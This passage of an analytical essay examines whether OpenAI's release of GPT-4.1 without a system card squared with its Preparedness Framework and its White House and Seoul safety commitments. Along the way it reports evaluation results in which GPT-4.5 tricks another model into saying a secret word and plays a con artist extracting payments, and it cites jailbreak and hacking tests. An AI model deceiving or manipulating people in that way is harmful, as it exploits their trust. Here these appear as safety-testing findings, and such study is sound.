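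The second problem is the easier one to answer. OpenAI could say that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model because of its size and that GPT-4.1 was smaller. This table compares the two models under each meaning:

| Meaning of "frontier" | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | No | No |
| Best at something | Yes, on long videos | Yes, on OpenAI's persuasion tests |
| Most training compute | Probably not | Probably, among OpenAI's models |
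| New kinds of use | No, apart from much longer inputs | No |
| System card at release | No | Yes |

Training compute is the only one of the four that matches OpenAI's decisions about which of the models got a system card. But OpenAI cannot have used it as a general rule, because o3-mini, one of its smaller models, also had a system card.

A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wrote a card when it was unsure what a model could do. GPT-4.5 was much larger and might have had abilities that nobody had planned for, so OpenAI had good reason to test it thoroughly. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5. The company ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout its training, and much of the work for a card must have been done by the time the model proved less impressive than hoped. GPT-4.1 may have looked like a routine improvement. That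 would be a sensible way to set priorities, though OpenAI did not give it as the reason.

The GPT-4.5 card also shows why it can be worth testing a model that is not the best overall. In one persuasion test, a model has to trick GPT-4o, which plays a human, into saying a secret word without becoming suspicious. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini, the previous best in OpenAI's February results, and 24% for deep research. In another test, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from someone with $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, partly by asking for just two or three dollars. OpenAI rated it medium risk for persuasion. Its scores in science and mathematics, where it was well behind the reasoning models, would not have predicted these persuasion results.

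### OpenAI's fuller defense in May

OpenAI gave a more detailed explanation on 14 May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. According to a post by its research lead Michelle Pokrass in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, OpenAI had planned to keep the model in the API but changed its mind because users asked for it. Paying subscribers could now choose GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone, including free users.

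Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* reproduces an X post by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that expanded on the reason OpenAI gave in April. Heidecke said that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output and no new ways of using a model, and that it was not more intelligent than o3. He wrote that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models". McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes the same two reasons and Heidecke's claim that GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests.

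Heidecke's first reason, about new kinds of use, applies even more strongly to ChatGPT than to the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-4.1 could take in only 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the subscription, and VentureBeat reported that earlier models had the same limits. Only developers could use longer inputs, and they had been doing so for a month.

The comparison with o3 is about overall ability, and it is accurate, since o3 had set records on several tests, including MultiChallenge. It is a little odd as a reason for the decision in April, because OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, and customers could not yet compare the two. But this makes little practical difference, because o1 was already on sale and beat GPT-4.1 on most tests, and deep research already ran on o3, according to Interconnects.

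The comparison rests on a reasonable argument. If OpenAI has tested a stronger model for dangerous capabilities and found the risk acceptable, a weaker model of the same general kind is unlikely to be more dangerous, so repeating all of o3's tests for GPT-4.1 might add little.

This argument is stronger for some risks than for others. It seems fairly convincing for help with biological weapons, because the reasoning models were generally ahead in the necessary skills (scientific knowledge, planning and fixing failed experiments). It is weaker for skills in which the generally stronger models are not always ahead, as GPT-4.5's persuasion results show. That example became less relevant on 15 April, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tests for under the Preparedness Framework.

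The argument does not work at all for the rest of a system card. How often a model refuses harmful requests, or keeps to a developer's rules when a user tries to talk it out of them, depends on how the company trained that model. A weaker model can easily be worse at both. In the GPT-4.5 card's tutoring test, where users tried to trick the model into giving away the answer, o1 withheld it 95% of the time, GPT-4.5 77% and GPT-4o 33%. o1's result would not have helped a company building a tutoring app on GPT-4o.

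Heidecke himself called the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 substantial. His two reasons could justify a shorter card without a full set of dangerous-capability tests, but not publishing nothing about refusals, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions. OpenAI published scores for those three areas in its Safety Evaluations Hub on the day of his post, a month after developers began building on the model.

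## What OpenAI's own safety policy required that week

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the day before it replaced its Preparedness Framework. The old version, a December 2023 beta, probably required OpenAI to give GPT-4.1 a risk rating, but not to publish the rating. In Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI promises to publish results, though that promise probably doesn't cover GPT-4.1. OpenAI's spokesperson cited Version 2 when CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, but strictly speaking, the beta still applied on the day of the release.

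### The beta, in force on 14 April

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run its dangerous-capability tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This included testing before, during and after training, after any major algorithmic breakthrough, and whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. The beta doesn't define effective compute, but the term usually means training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

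The beta also doesn't specify which model to measure the doubling from. GPT-4.1 almost certainly did not reach twice the effective compute of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, but it may have reached twice that of GPT-4o, the model it improved on. OpenAI has not published the training compute for any of the three, so outsiders can't confirm either comparison.

The doubling was only one trigger; another was "any non-trivial capability change." *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the doubling as a minimum, with tests "at least" that often. The second trigger is much broader, and GPT-4.1 clearly meets it when compared with GPT-4o. It was much better at repairing real software, and OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

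OpenAI could reply that GPT-4.1 should be compared with its most capable models. The beta framework was meant to track the company's current level of catastrophic risk, and a model weaker than o1 or deep research might leave that level unchanged. In its December 2023 summary, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models", so the limit to frontier models predates April 2025.

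The deployment rule is harder to avoid. OpenAI kept a scorecard with ratings in the four risk categories, before and after safeguards, and could release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Taken literally, the rule requires a score for every model OpenAI releases. OpenAI might have inferred GPT-4.1's score from the results of stronger models, which would have been reasonable for most categories, but it has not published a score or said how it arrived at one.

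The beta required OpenAI to make reports and decisions visible to its board and, with some redactions, inside the company, but it did not require OpenAI to make any of this public. It mentions system cards only in a list of OpenAI's existing safety processes. In practice, OpenAI published its risk ratings in system cards, as it did for GPT-4.5, which it rated medium overall.

The beta provided for one outside check, an audit of the scorecard tests by independent third parties. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI ignored that commitment. Version 2 replaced it with outside evaluation where OpenAI considers it warranted, which he called weaker but more honest.

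### Which releases Version 2 covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology, for example, if it gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and it describes them in an internal Safeguards Report.

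A deployment is covered if it is new or updated and has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Safeguards Reports were new in Version 2, and OpenAI had not yet found any of its models to be High, so presumably none existed. GPT-4.1's deployment was therefore covered if the model had a plausible chance of being High in at least one category.

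GPT-4.1 probably did not reach High in any category. Two days after its release, OpenAI reported that o3, a stronger model overall, had not. In biology, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of High, but GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models in science. Cybersecurity is less clear. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of professional-level hacking challenges in February and o3 solved 59% in April, each with 12 attempts per challenge, and GPT-4.1's result could lie anywhere in that range. But even o3's score did not make it High, partly because it could not break into a simulated company network without being given part of the solution.

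Version 2 also lists four examples of covered deployments:

- Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, "e.g., OpenAI o1 or OpenAI o3". Version 2 doesn't define "frontier", and GPT-4.1 does not qualify on overall ability. The mention of o1 gives critics an argument, because GPT-4.1 was better than o1 at repairing software. OpenAI can answer that o1 was at the frontier when it came out in December 2024, four months before GPT-4.1.
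- Any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier. GPT-4.1 is a model on which developers build agents. One early tester, the coding company Windsurf, found it 30% more efficient than GPT-4o at using tools, but OpenAI's deep research agent had already scored higher at repairing software, so this example doesn't fit.
- A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. GPT-4.1 was a new model in April. The example became relevant in May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, but users there got no capability that developers lacked, so it probably doesn't fit either.
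- Incremental updates or distilled models (models trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is the closest fit.

The increases were significant. GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6% in competition mathematics, against 8.6% for GPT-4o mini. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, called the new series smarter and cheaper "across the board" than the GPT-4o series. But whether the increases were unexpected depends on OpenAI's forecasts, which it has not published. Because of the word "unexpectedly", this example would not cover a large gain that OpenAI had planned for, but might cover a smaller one that surprised the company.

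OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model therefore addresses only one of the four examples. The list is not complete, so a model that matches none of them can still meet the general test. The better defense under Version 2 is that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of being High. OpenAI's spokesperson suggested something close to this by citing that test.

#### Models made from other models

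Under a footnote to the examples, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already found to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it made GPT-4.1, so it isn't clear that the footnote applies. When GPT-4.5 came out, Interconnects wrote that OpenAI had likely distilled the latest GPT-4o from it. If OpenAI also distilled GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.5, the footnote would help the company, because GPT-4.5 had a medium rating and beat GPT-4.1 on most of the tests that included both. If GPT-4.1 came from GPT-4o instead, the gains in OpenAI's announcement suggest that capability had increased significantly. The footnote doesn't include the word "unexpectedly", so those gains would count even if OpenAI had planned them. If OpenAI trained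 GPT-4.1 from scratch, the footnote is irrelevant.

The footnote also mentions only "safety measures", not testing. OpenAI may have meant it to limit testing too, since it is in the part of Version 2 about which models to test.

### The Safety Advisory Group

When it is unclear whether Version 2 covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI has not published any decision by the group about GPT-4.1. The group may have decided that GPT-4.1 was not covered, or nobody may have thought the case unclear enough to refer. Version 2 has no rule about who must refer a case to the group, and it does not require OpenAI to announce the outcome.

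For a covered model, staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, who makes the final decision on deployment.

The group is not independent of the leadership it advises, which appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the beta, leadership was supposed to consult the board about these appointments, but Version 2 omits this. Both versions let leadership decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", and let the board reverse a decision. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted and doubted that the group or the board would object successfully.

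OpenAI must record the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. So if the group considered GPT-4.1, there should be a record, but only insiders can ask to see it.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

Unlike the beta, Version 2 commits OpenAI to releasing information about its Preparedness results "for major deployments", including the scope of testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. OpenAI may shorten or redact this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

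Version 2 does not define "major," and it predates the governance framework OpenAI adopted in 2026. GPT-4.1 looks like a major deployment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI offered it to all API developers as the replacement for GPT-4.5, and a month later made GPT-4.1 mini available to every ChatGPT user. But the commitment concerns results under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI may have had no results to publish if GPT-4.1 was not a covered deployment. Even if it had results, Version 2 would not have required a full system card. A document on the three tracked categories would have been enough, with nothing on refusals or jailbreaks.

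The blog post that accompanied Version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is worded differently. In it, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and gave six examples of releases for which it had done so: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

This list is awkward for OpenAI, which had told developers one day earlier that GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". If GPT-4o was a frontier model, it may seem strange that GPT-4.1 was not.

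The best reply is that GPT-4o was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in May 2024, but by April 2025 a model could beat it easily and still be far behind the best. This seems right, because otherwise any new model that beat GPT-4o would count as frontier no matter when it was released, even if it was small and cheap.

The reply is weaker for two other models on the list. OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, when o1 was already available. Although o3-mini was smaller, it beat o1 in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and software repair in OpenAI's April table. So o3-mini can count as a frontier model, but mainly because of its strength in certain areas, and GPT-4.1 beat it at software repair. OpenAI could still point out that deep research had done better than either.

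OpenAI had deleted the sentence saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, and it now listed GPT-4.5 among its examples of frontier releases. This suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind about the model, which leaves size as the main difference between it and GPT-4.1. But a list in a blog post is weak evidence of how a company applies a definition.

The promise to publish "with" each release also didn't quite match past practice, since people were already using GPT-4o and deep research when OpenAI published its reports on them.

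### What OpenAI published for o3 and o4-mini

On 16 April OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, an example of a published decision under Version 2. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model was High in any category. Neither needed a Safeguards Report, but OpenAI still published the test results.

OpenAI published the test results behind that conclusion, so anyone who thinks it set the High threshold in the wrong place can use them to argue the point. In one biology test, the models had to find and fix serious errors in 108 laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates, and every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. The security company Pattern Labs also tested the models' hacking skills. Each model solved most of the easy challenges and none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded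 that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

o4-mini is the more useful comparison with GPT-4.1. It was a smaller model than o3 and did worse on most of the hacking tests, yet OpenAI reported its results in the same card. Being weaker than the company's best model was evidently not enough to leave a model out. The two cases do differ, because o4-mini was a new reasoning model that came out alongside o3, so including it took little extra work, and it was much better at hacking challenges than OpenAI's earlier models.

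Still, OpenAI could have included GPT-4.1 in that card too. For the simulated network attacks, the card gives results for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini for comparison, but not for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. That August, OpenAI did include smaller models in a card for larger ones. Its *GPT-5* system card focuses on the main models but gives results for the others in an appendix, including a "nano" model that OpenAI described as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano.

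### Does Version 2 guarantee anything?

Even if GPT-4.1 had clearly been a covered deployment, Version 2 might not have required OpenAI to do much. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that Version 2 guarantees no safety practice.

Coggins and colleagues analyzed the policy using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for people to do. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving. They classified the policy's passages by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI chose to test for with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories.

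They concluded that version 2 requires no tests and requests them for only a few risks, leaving 21 of the 24 categories without priority. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

The conclusion about the chief executive is the strongest, because it follows directly from the rules on who decides. The board can reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable check, partly because the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023. They also say that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the 2024 announcement of its original members, but Altman left the committee in September of that year.

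The other two conclusions are weaker. Coggins and colleagues say that Version 2 requires nothing, partly because it is only a PDF file, but that is true of any voluntary company policy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's is worse than others. Their evidence on "medium" capabilities is that OpenAI removed the label because it had played no practical role. The beta already allowed the release of medium models, so removing the label looks more like simplifying the policy than encouraging their release.

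OpenAI could also reply that the framework is deliberately narrow. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI handles other risks separately. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini for other problems, including disallowed content, jailbreaks, bias and deception. The reply is good for those two models but weaker for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI published none of those wider tests when it released that model either.

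Version 2 does weaken the testing itself in one way. Under the beta, OpenAI was to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this change. GPT-4.1's weights were not public, so under the new rules OpenAI could probably have tested it without fine-tuning it for misuse.

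## The criticism and whether the release broke the White House commitments

OpenAI's critics mostly objected that it had released GPT-4.1 without saying how the model did on safety tests, and some worried about what the company might leave out next. Few thought the model was especially dangerous. The more serious accusation, that OpenAI broke the White House commitments, depends on whether they covered any new model that surpassed those of July 2023 or only one that surpassed those of April 2025.

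### The precedent

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who compared GPT-4.1 with rival companies' models, wrote two days after the release that the model added very little risk beyond that of models already available. He assumed that safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, which he thought was understandable, but he stressed that this was only an assumption. He had found nothing about safety in OpenAI's announcement, so he could not tell whether OpenAI had successfully applied its other models' safeguards to GPT-4.1.

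He disliked the precedent more than the release itself. He complained that OpenAI had not written even one sentence saying that it had run its usual tests, that GPT-4.1 had done well on them and that the model added no risk. OpenAI had published a very similar statement seven weeks earlier in the GPT-4.5 system card, where it wrote that it had tested the model extensively and had not found it significantly riskier than the models already in use.

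OpenAI can't easily answer this criticism by pointing to the work a full system card takes, because writing one sentence to say the tests were done takes almost no work. If the tests were not done by 14 April, OpenAI could not honestly have written that sentence, and customers would have wanted to know that the tests were not done.

One sentence with no numbers would have been weak evidence that the model was safe. Its main value would have been that OpenAI could be held accountable if it were false. A company that tells customers it has tested a product when it hasn't is deceiving them, and the FTC can act against deception much more easily than against silence. OpenAI gave this kind of assurance in May, when Johannes Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests, but developers had been building on the model for a month by then.

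The precedent did not become a general rule. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* covered even the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. This is only mild evidence against Mowshowitz's worry, because the new nano model came out with OpenAI's flagship, which was getting a card anyway. A company is most tempted to skip the card when a model comes out on its own, as GPT-4.1 did.

### Risks from lower prices and higher speed

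Mowshowitz also argued that a model can create new risks without being smarter, because lower costs and higher speed can make a harmful activity practical or profitable.

Suppose a fraudster wants a million personalized messages of about 500 tokens each. Those 500 million output tokens would cost $4,000 with GPT-4.1, $800 with GPT-4.1 mini and $200 with GPT-4.1 nano, ignoring the cost of the prompts. If each message earns a tenth of a cent on average, the fraudster brings in $1,000, so the scheme loses money with GPT-4.1 but makes money with either of the smaller models.

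This is a good argument against relying only on comparisons with stronger models. Heidecke's point that GPT-4.1 was not more intelligent than o3 doesn't address it, since o3's tests show what a model can do but not how cheaply a slightly weaker one could do it. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't address it either, because it covers only capabilities that could cause severe harm and no longer includes persuasion. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would deal with that kind of misuse through research into detecting influence campaigns and stricter controls on licensing.

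It is less clear that GPT-4.1 made much difference in practice. OpenAI already sold GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that could write plausible messages, so any new risk would have to come from tasks that GPT-4o mini did badly and GPT-4.1 mini did well. A system card might not have settled this, because OpenAI's cards mostly reported success rates and included little about the cost of each success.

### Models that many businesses use

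Another objection was that GPT-4.1 would affect many people. Dominik Jurinčić, whose company SplxAI had moved its test chatbot to the new model, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between frontier models and others "makes sense from a consistency standpoint". But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected many companies to switch and thought OpenAI should have taken that into account.

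Jurinčić's company sells safety testing, so it benefits when customers worry about this, but his argument is still strong. A weakness in a model's refusals matters more when thousands of companies build on the model, and a definition of "frontier" based on ability doesn't account for that. The passages that OpenAI's spokesperson cited to CyberScoop explain why OpenAI concentrates on severe harms and the most powerful models, but they don't address his concern about ordinary misuse of a popular one.

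Manton Reece, a software developer, did not want to overreact, but wrote that "as an OpenAI customer it is a little concerning". He said system cards were fascinating and the transparency was good, even if they didn't give a perfect picture. His post is not evidence of what developers in general thought. Nick Farina and other early users whom Mowshowitz quoted wrote about the model's speed, price and coding, and hardly mentioned safety.

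### What former OpenAI staff said

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company the same week, but for dropping the tests of fine-tuned models from its Preparedness Framework. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that people "can totally disagree" about whether such tests are necessary, and that it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. He wanted the company to be clearer that it had removed this one.

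Adler's complaint resembles the criticism of the GPT-4.1 release in that both are about OpenAI doing less without saying so plainly. But these remarks don't show that he objected to the GPT-4.1 decision. They concern fine-tuning tests, which examine what a model could do after someone had trained it for harm, and OpenAI could have kept those tests and still published nothing about GPT-4.1. Adler was also "overall happy" to see the framework updated, according to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete.

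Lovely also spoke to anonymous former employees. One wrote that safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This person was describing OpenAI in general and did not mention GPT-4.1. If the account is accurate, some of the staff releasing a model may not have known which promises applied to it, and a missing report could be an oversight as easily as a decision.

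### Lovely's report on OpenAI's safety staff

Lovely's article, published the day after the release, was mainly about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepping down as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. He had taken over the team in July 2024, and announced on LinkedIn that he had left the role three weeks earlier to work as an "intern" on health care applications. OpenAI itself had not announced the change.

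GPT-4.1 came out a few weeks after the head of Preparedness had left the role. OpenAI's spokesperson told Lovely that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months, and had divided the preparedness work among several teams. By this account, the group was responsible for deciding which safeguards a release needed, but the statement doesn't show whether it considered GPT-4.1. Lovely noted that Version 2 of the framework does not name the group's members.

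He treated the missing report as one of several signs that OpenAI was taking safety less seriously. He also cited the late report on deep research and a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, which the company's spokesperson considered unfair. The pattern is worrying, but it is weak evidence about this release, because a company can cut corners in general and still be right that a particular model didn't need a system card.

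Lovely also wrote that OpenAI had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to testing frontier models before release and publishing the results at launch. The Seoul text requires less than that, and OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was not capable enough to be covered.

### The accusation about the White House commitments

No named critic seems to have said that OpenAI broke the White House commitments by releasing GPT-4.1. Lovely mentioned those commitments when discussing Google, but cited only the Seoul commitments when discussing GPT-4.1. The accusation is therefore best treated as an argument from the text of the White House commitments, unsupported by anyone's reputation or inside knowledge.

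Critics had just made this argument against Google. Five days before GPT-4.1 came out, Nolan and Kahn reported in Fortune (2025) that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said violated the company's promises to the US government and at an international summit. OpenAI had signed the same pledge on the same day, and it too had now released a model without a report.

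Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". If that was true, it was more powerful than the industry frontier on almost any reading of the scope clause. GPT-4.1, however, was behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and several of OpenAI's own models, so the case against OpenAI depends on how one interprets "current industry frontier".

#### If the frontier is fixed at July 2023

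On the fixed reading, "current" means current when the companies signed. The commitments cover a new model if it is more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, no matter what has come out since.

GPT-4.1 clearly meets this condition. It beat GPT-4o on nearly every test in OpenAI's announcement, and GPT-4o was a later and generally stronger model than GPT-4. GPT-4.1 mini very probably meets it too. GPT-4.1 nano is harder to judge because its results were uneven.

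The best textual evidence for this reading is the list of named models. The White House text describes models "more powerful than any currently released models, including GPT-4", and a reader in July 2023 could have listed every model that a new one had to beat. The sixth commitment's stated aim also supports a wide scope, because it is for users to know what the AI systems they deal with can and cannot do, and people use many models that are not the best in the world. The introduction to the commitments says that companies have a duty to test their products before introducing them to the public and to publish the results, and it doesn't limit this duty to the most powerful products.

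But a statement of purpose carries little weight against a clause written to limit the promise. The fixed reading also becomes less practical every year. As models improve, more small and cheap ones surpass GPT-4, until companies would have to publish a report on almost everything they release. It's hard to believe that seven competing companies meant to promise that, since they expected the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, which could have taken many years.

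#### If the frontier moves

On the moving reading, "current" means current when the new model comes out. The commitments then required a report only if GPT-4.1 was more powerful overall than every model released by 14 April 2025, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the model behind deep research. It wasn't, so OpenAI owed no report.

The wording also supports this. The list of models follows "e.g." and "including", which suggests that they are examples of the frontier rather than its definition. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien read the clause as aimed at "frontier models", a term that would make little sense if, years later, it still included every model better than GPT-4.

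OpenAI's response to the criticism also supports the moving reading. When CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, a company spokesperson cited OpenAI's 2023 post, which contains the scope clause. CyberScoop described the clause as a statement about where OpenAI would prioritize its safety testing, but in the post it limits the commitments that mention particular models, including the one on public reports. The clause would have counted against OpenAI on the fixed reading, so the spokesperson must have been relying on the moving one. This is stronger evidence of how OpenAI understood the promise in 2025, when the moving reading suited it, than of what the signatories meant in 2023.

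News coverage has also tended to treat the frontier as something that can move. In July, Fortune (2025) described the pledge as covering major public releases "more powerful than the current state-of-the-art tech".

#### What the readings imply for other models

Neither reading matches what OpenAI actually published:

| Release | Covered if fixed at July 2023? | Covered if moving? | System card at release? |
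|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Probably | Probably | No |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | Yes | Probably | No |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| o3, April 2025 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

If the fixed reading is right, OpenAI probably broke the commitment well before GPT-4.1. If the moving reading is right, it did more than it promised with GPT-4.5, which was less capable overall than its reasoning models, and probably with o4-mini.

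GPT-4 Turbo may be a better example of a broken promise than GPT-4.1. It came out less than four months after the commitments, when GPT-4 was still at the frontier, and OpenAI sold it as a more capable version of GPT-4. The commitments therefore probably covered it on both readings, yet OpenAI did not list a system card for it in its February 2025 summary. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4 Turbo was an update to a model it had already documented, and that its system card for GPT-4's image input covered part of what was new. The second reply seems fair for images but not for text.

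### How a rival's launch can end the duty

Reading the commitments' "frontier" as one that moves over time is probably better, but it creates a strange rule, because whether a company owes a report then depends partly on what its competitors have recently released.

Under the White House commitments, whether OpenAI should publish a report on a new model can depend on what its competitors have released. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Monday that is better than anything on sale. The commitments would call for a public report, unless Google released something better on Sunday. OpenAI's model would still be just as capable and just as helpful to a criminal, and its customers would need the same information about its limits.

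A rival's model raises the threshold for reporting even if the rival publishes no report on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and from then on the White House pledge required a report from OpenAI only for a model more powerful than Gemini. Google's release could therefore break the pledge while making it easier for the other signatories to keep it. GPT-4.1 would have been outside the scope anyway because it was also less powerful than o1, but a slightly stronger model might have been exempt only because of Gemini.

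The rival doesn't have to be a signatory either. Fortune reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its frontier model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments. If Grok 4 was the most powerful model at the time, its release raised the level of capability that signatories' later models had to exceed for the commitments to cover them.

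Requiring reports only for models that go beyond what is available makes sense if the purpose of the reports is to warn the public about abilities nobody has had before. This reasoning works reasonably well for dangerous capabilities but, like Heidecke's comparison with o3, works badly for refusals, jailbreaks and bias.

The version the White House wrote for later signatories in September 2023 avoids part of the problem by comparing a new model only with the same company's best, so a rival's launch makes no difference. That version would not have covered GPT-4.1 either, because o1 was more capable overall.

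The September version also has a loophole, because it uses the word "produced" where the July version uses "released". A company with a very strong model that it uses only internally could keep releasing weaker ones indefinitely without having to report on them, even if each was better than anything it had released before. In April 2025 OpenAI was two days from releasing o3, so under the September wording it could have compared GPT-4.1 with o3 as well.

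### Was it a "significant" public release?

The sixth commitment covers only "new significant model public releases". OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.1 was not one, though it doesn't seem to have done so.

An API release is probably a public release. Any developer could sign up and pay for GPT-4.1, and the public could then use it through developers' products. The scope clause lists Amazon's Titan among "currently released models", and Amazon offered Titan to businesses through its cloud service, not as a consumer product. OpenAI has also documented models for API customers, such as the nano model in the GPT-5 card.

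Developers are users too, so the commitment to inform "users" covers them, and many of them can't do serious safety testing. This answers the best contrary argument, which is that developers aren't the "users" the commitment meant because they are professionals who can test a model themselves. In any case, that argument stopped applying on 14 May 2025, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and made it available to people who aren't developers.

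"Significant" is vaguer, since it could refer to a model's abilities, how many people use it or the risks it creates. GPT-4.1 was significant in the first two senses. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4.1 mini "a significant leap" for small models, and it expected developers to move to GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.5. OpenAI has a better case on risk, since even Mowshowitz thought the release added very little risk. But if "significant" meant only "risky", a company would have to decide how dangerous a model was before it knew whether it had to publish a report on the model's dangers.

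Companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope" and reports for all "significant" ones. The difference in wording is probably accidental. Both commitments cover only models within scope, so whichever word applies, OpenAI's better defense is the scope clause.

The scope clause is hard to avoid because the sentence in the sixth commitment that promises reports includes the words "within scope". A critic might reply that the clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and that the commitment's title refers generally to reporting "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". But the title is too loose to prove much on its own, and OpenAI did report GPT-4.1's capabilities and a few of its limitations at launch.

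### How far a breach is shown

OpenAI probably did not break the White House commitments by releasing GPT-4.1. The release was a breach only if "current industry frontier" means the frontier when the commitments were made, which is possible but seems less likely than the frontier at the time of each release. If the earlier frontier is the right one, the other conditions are fairly easy to meet, because GPT-4.1 was new, publicly available and significant in the ordinary sense of the word.

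Even then, OpenAI did not necessarily breach the commitments on 14 April, because they set no deadline for a report. A critic would have to argue either that a report is useful only if published around the time of release, which is sensible but not in the text, or that what OpenAI published later was not enough.

The second argument is stronger, because the commitment calls for a discussion of societal risks such as fairness and bias, and the Safety Evaluations Hub, where OpenAI published its GPT-4.1 results on 14 May, had no heading for them. Neowin described the hub's contents as a subset of OpenAI's safety evaluations. The hub also had no dangerous-capability results, although the commitment allows a company to withhold those where publishing them would be irresponsible. So on the fixed reading, OpenAI had published part of the required report a month late and still had to publish the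 rest.

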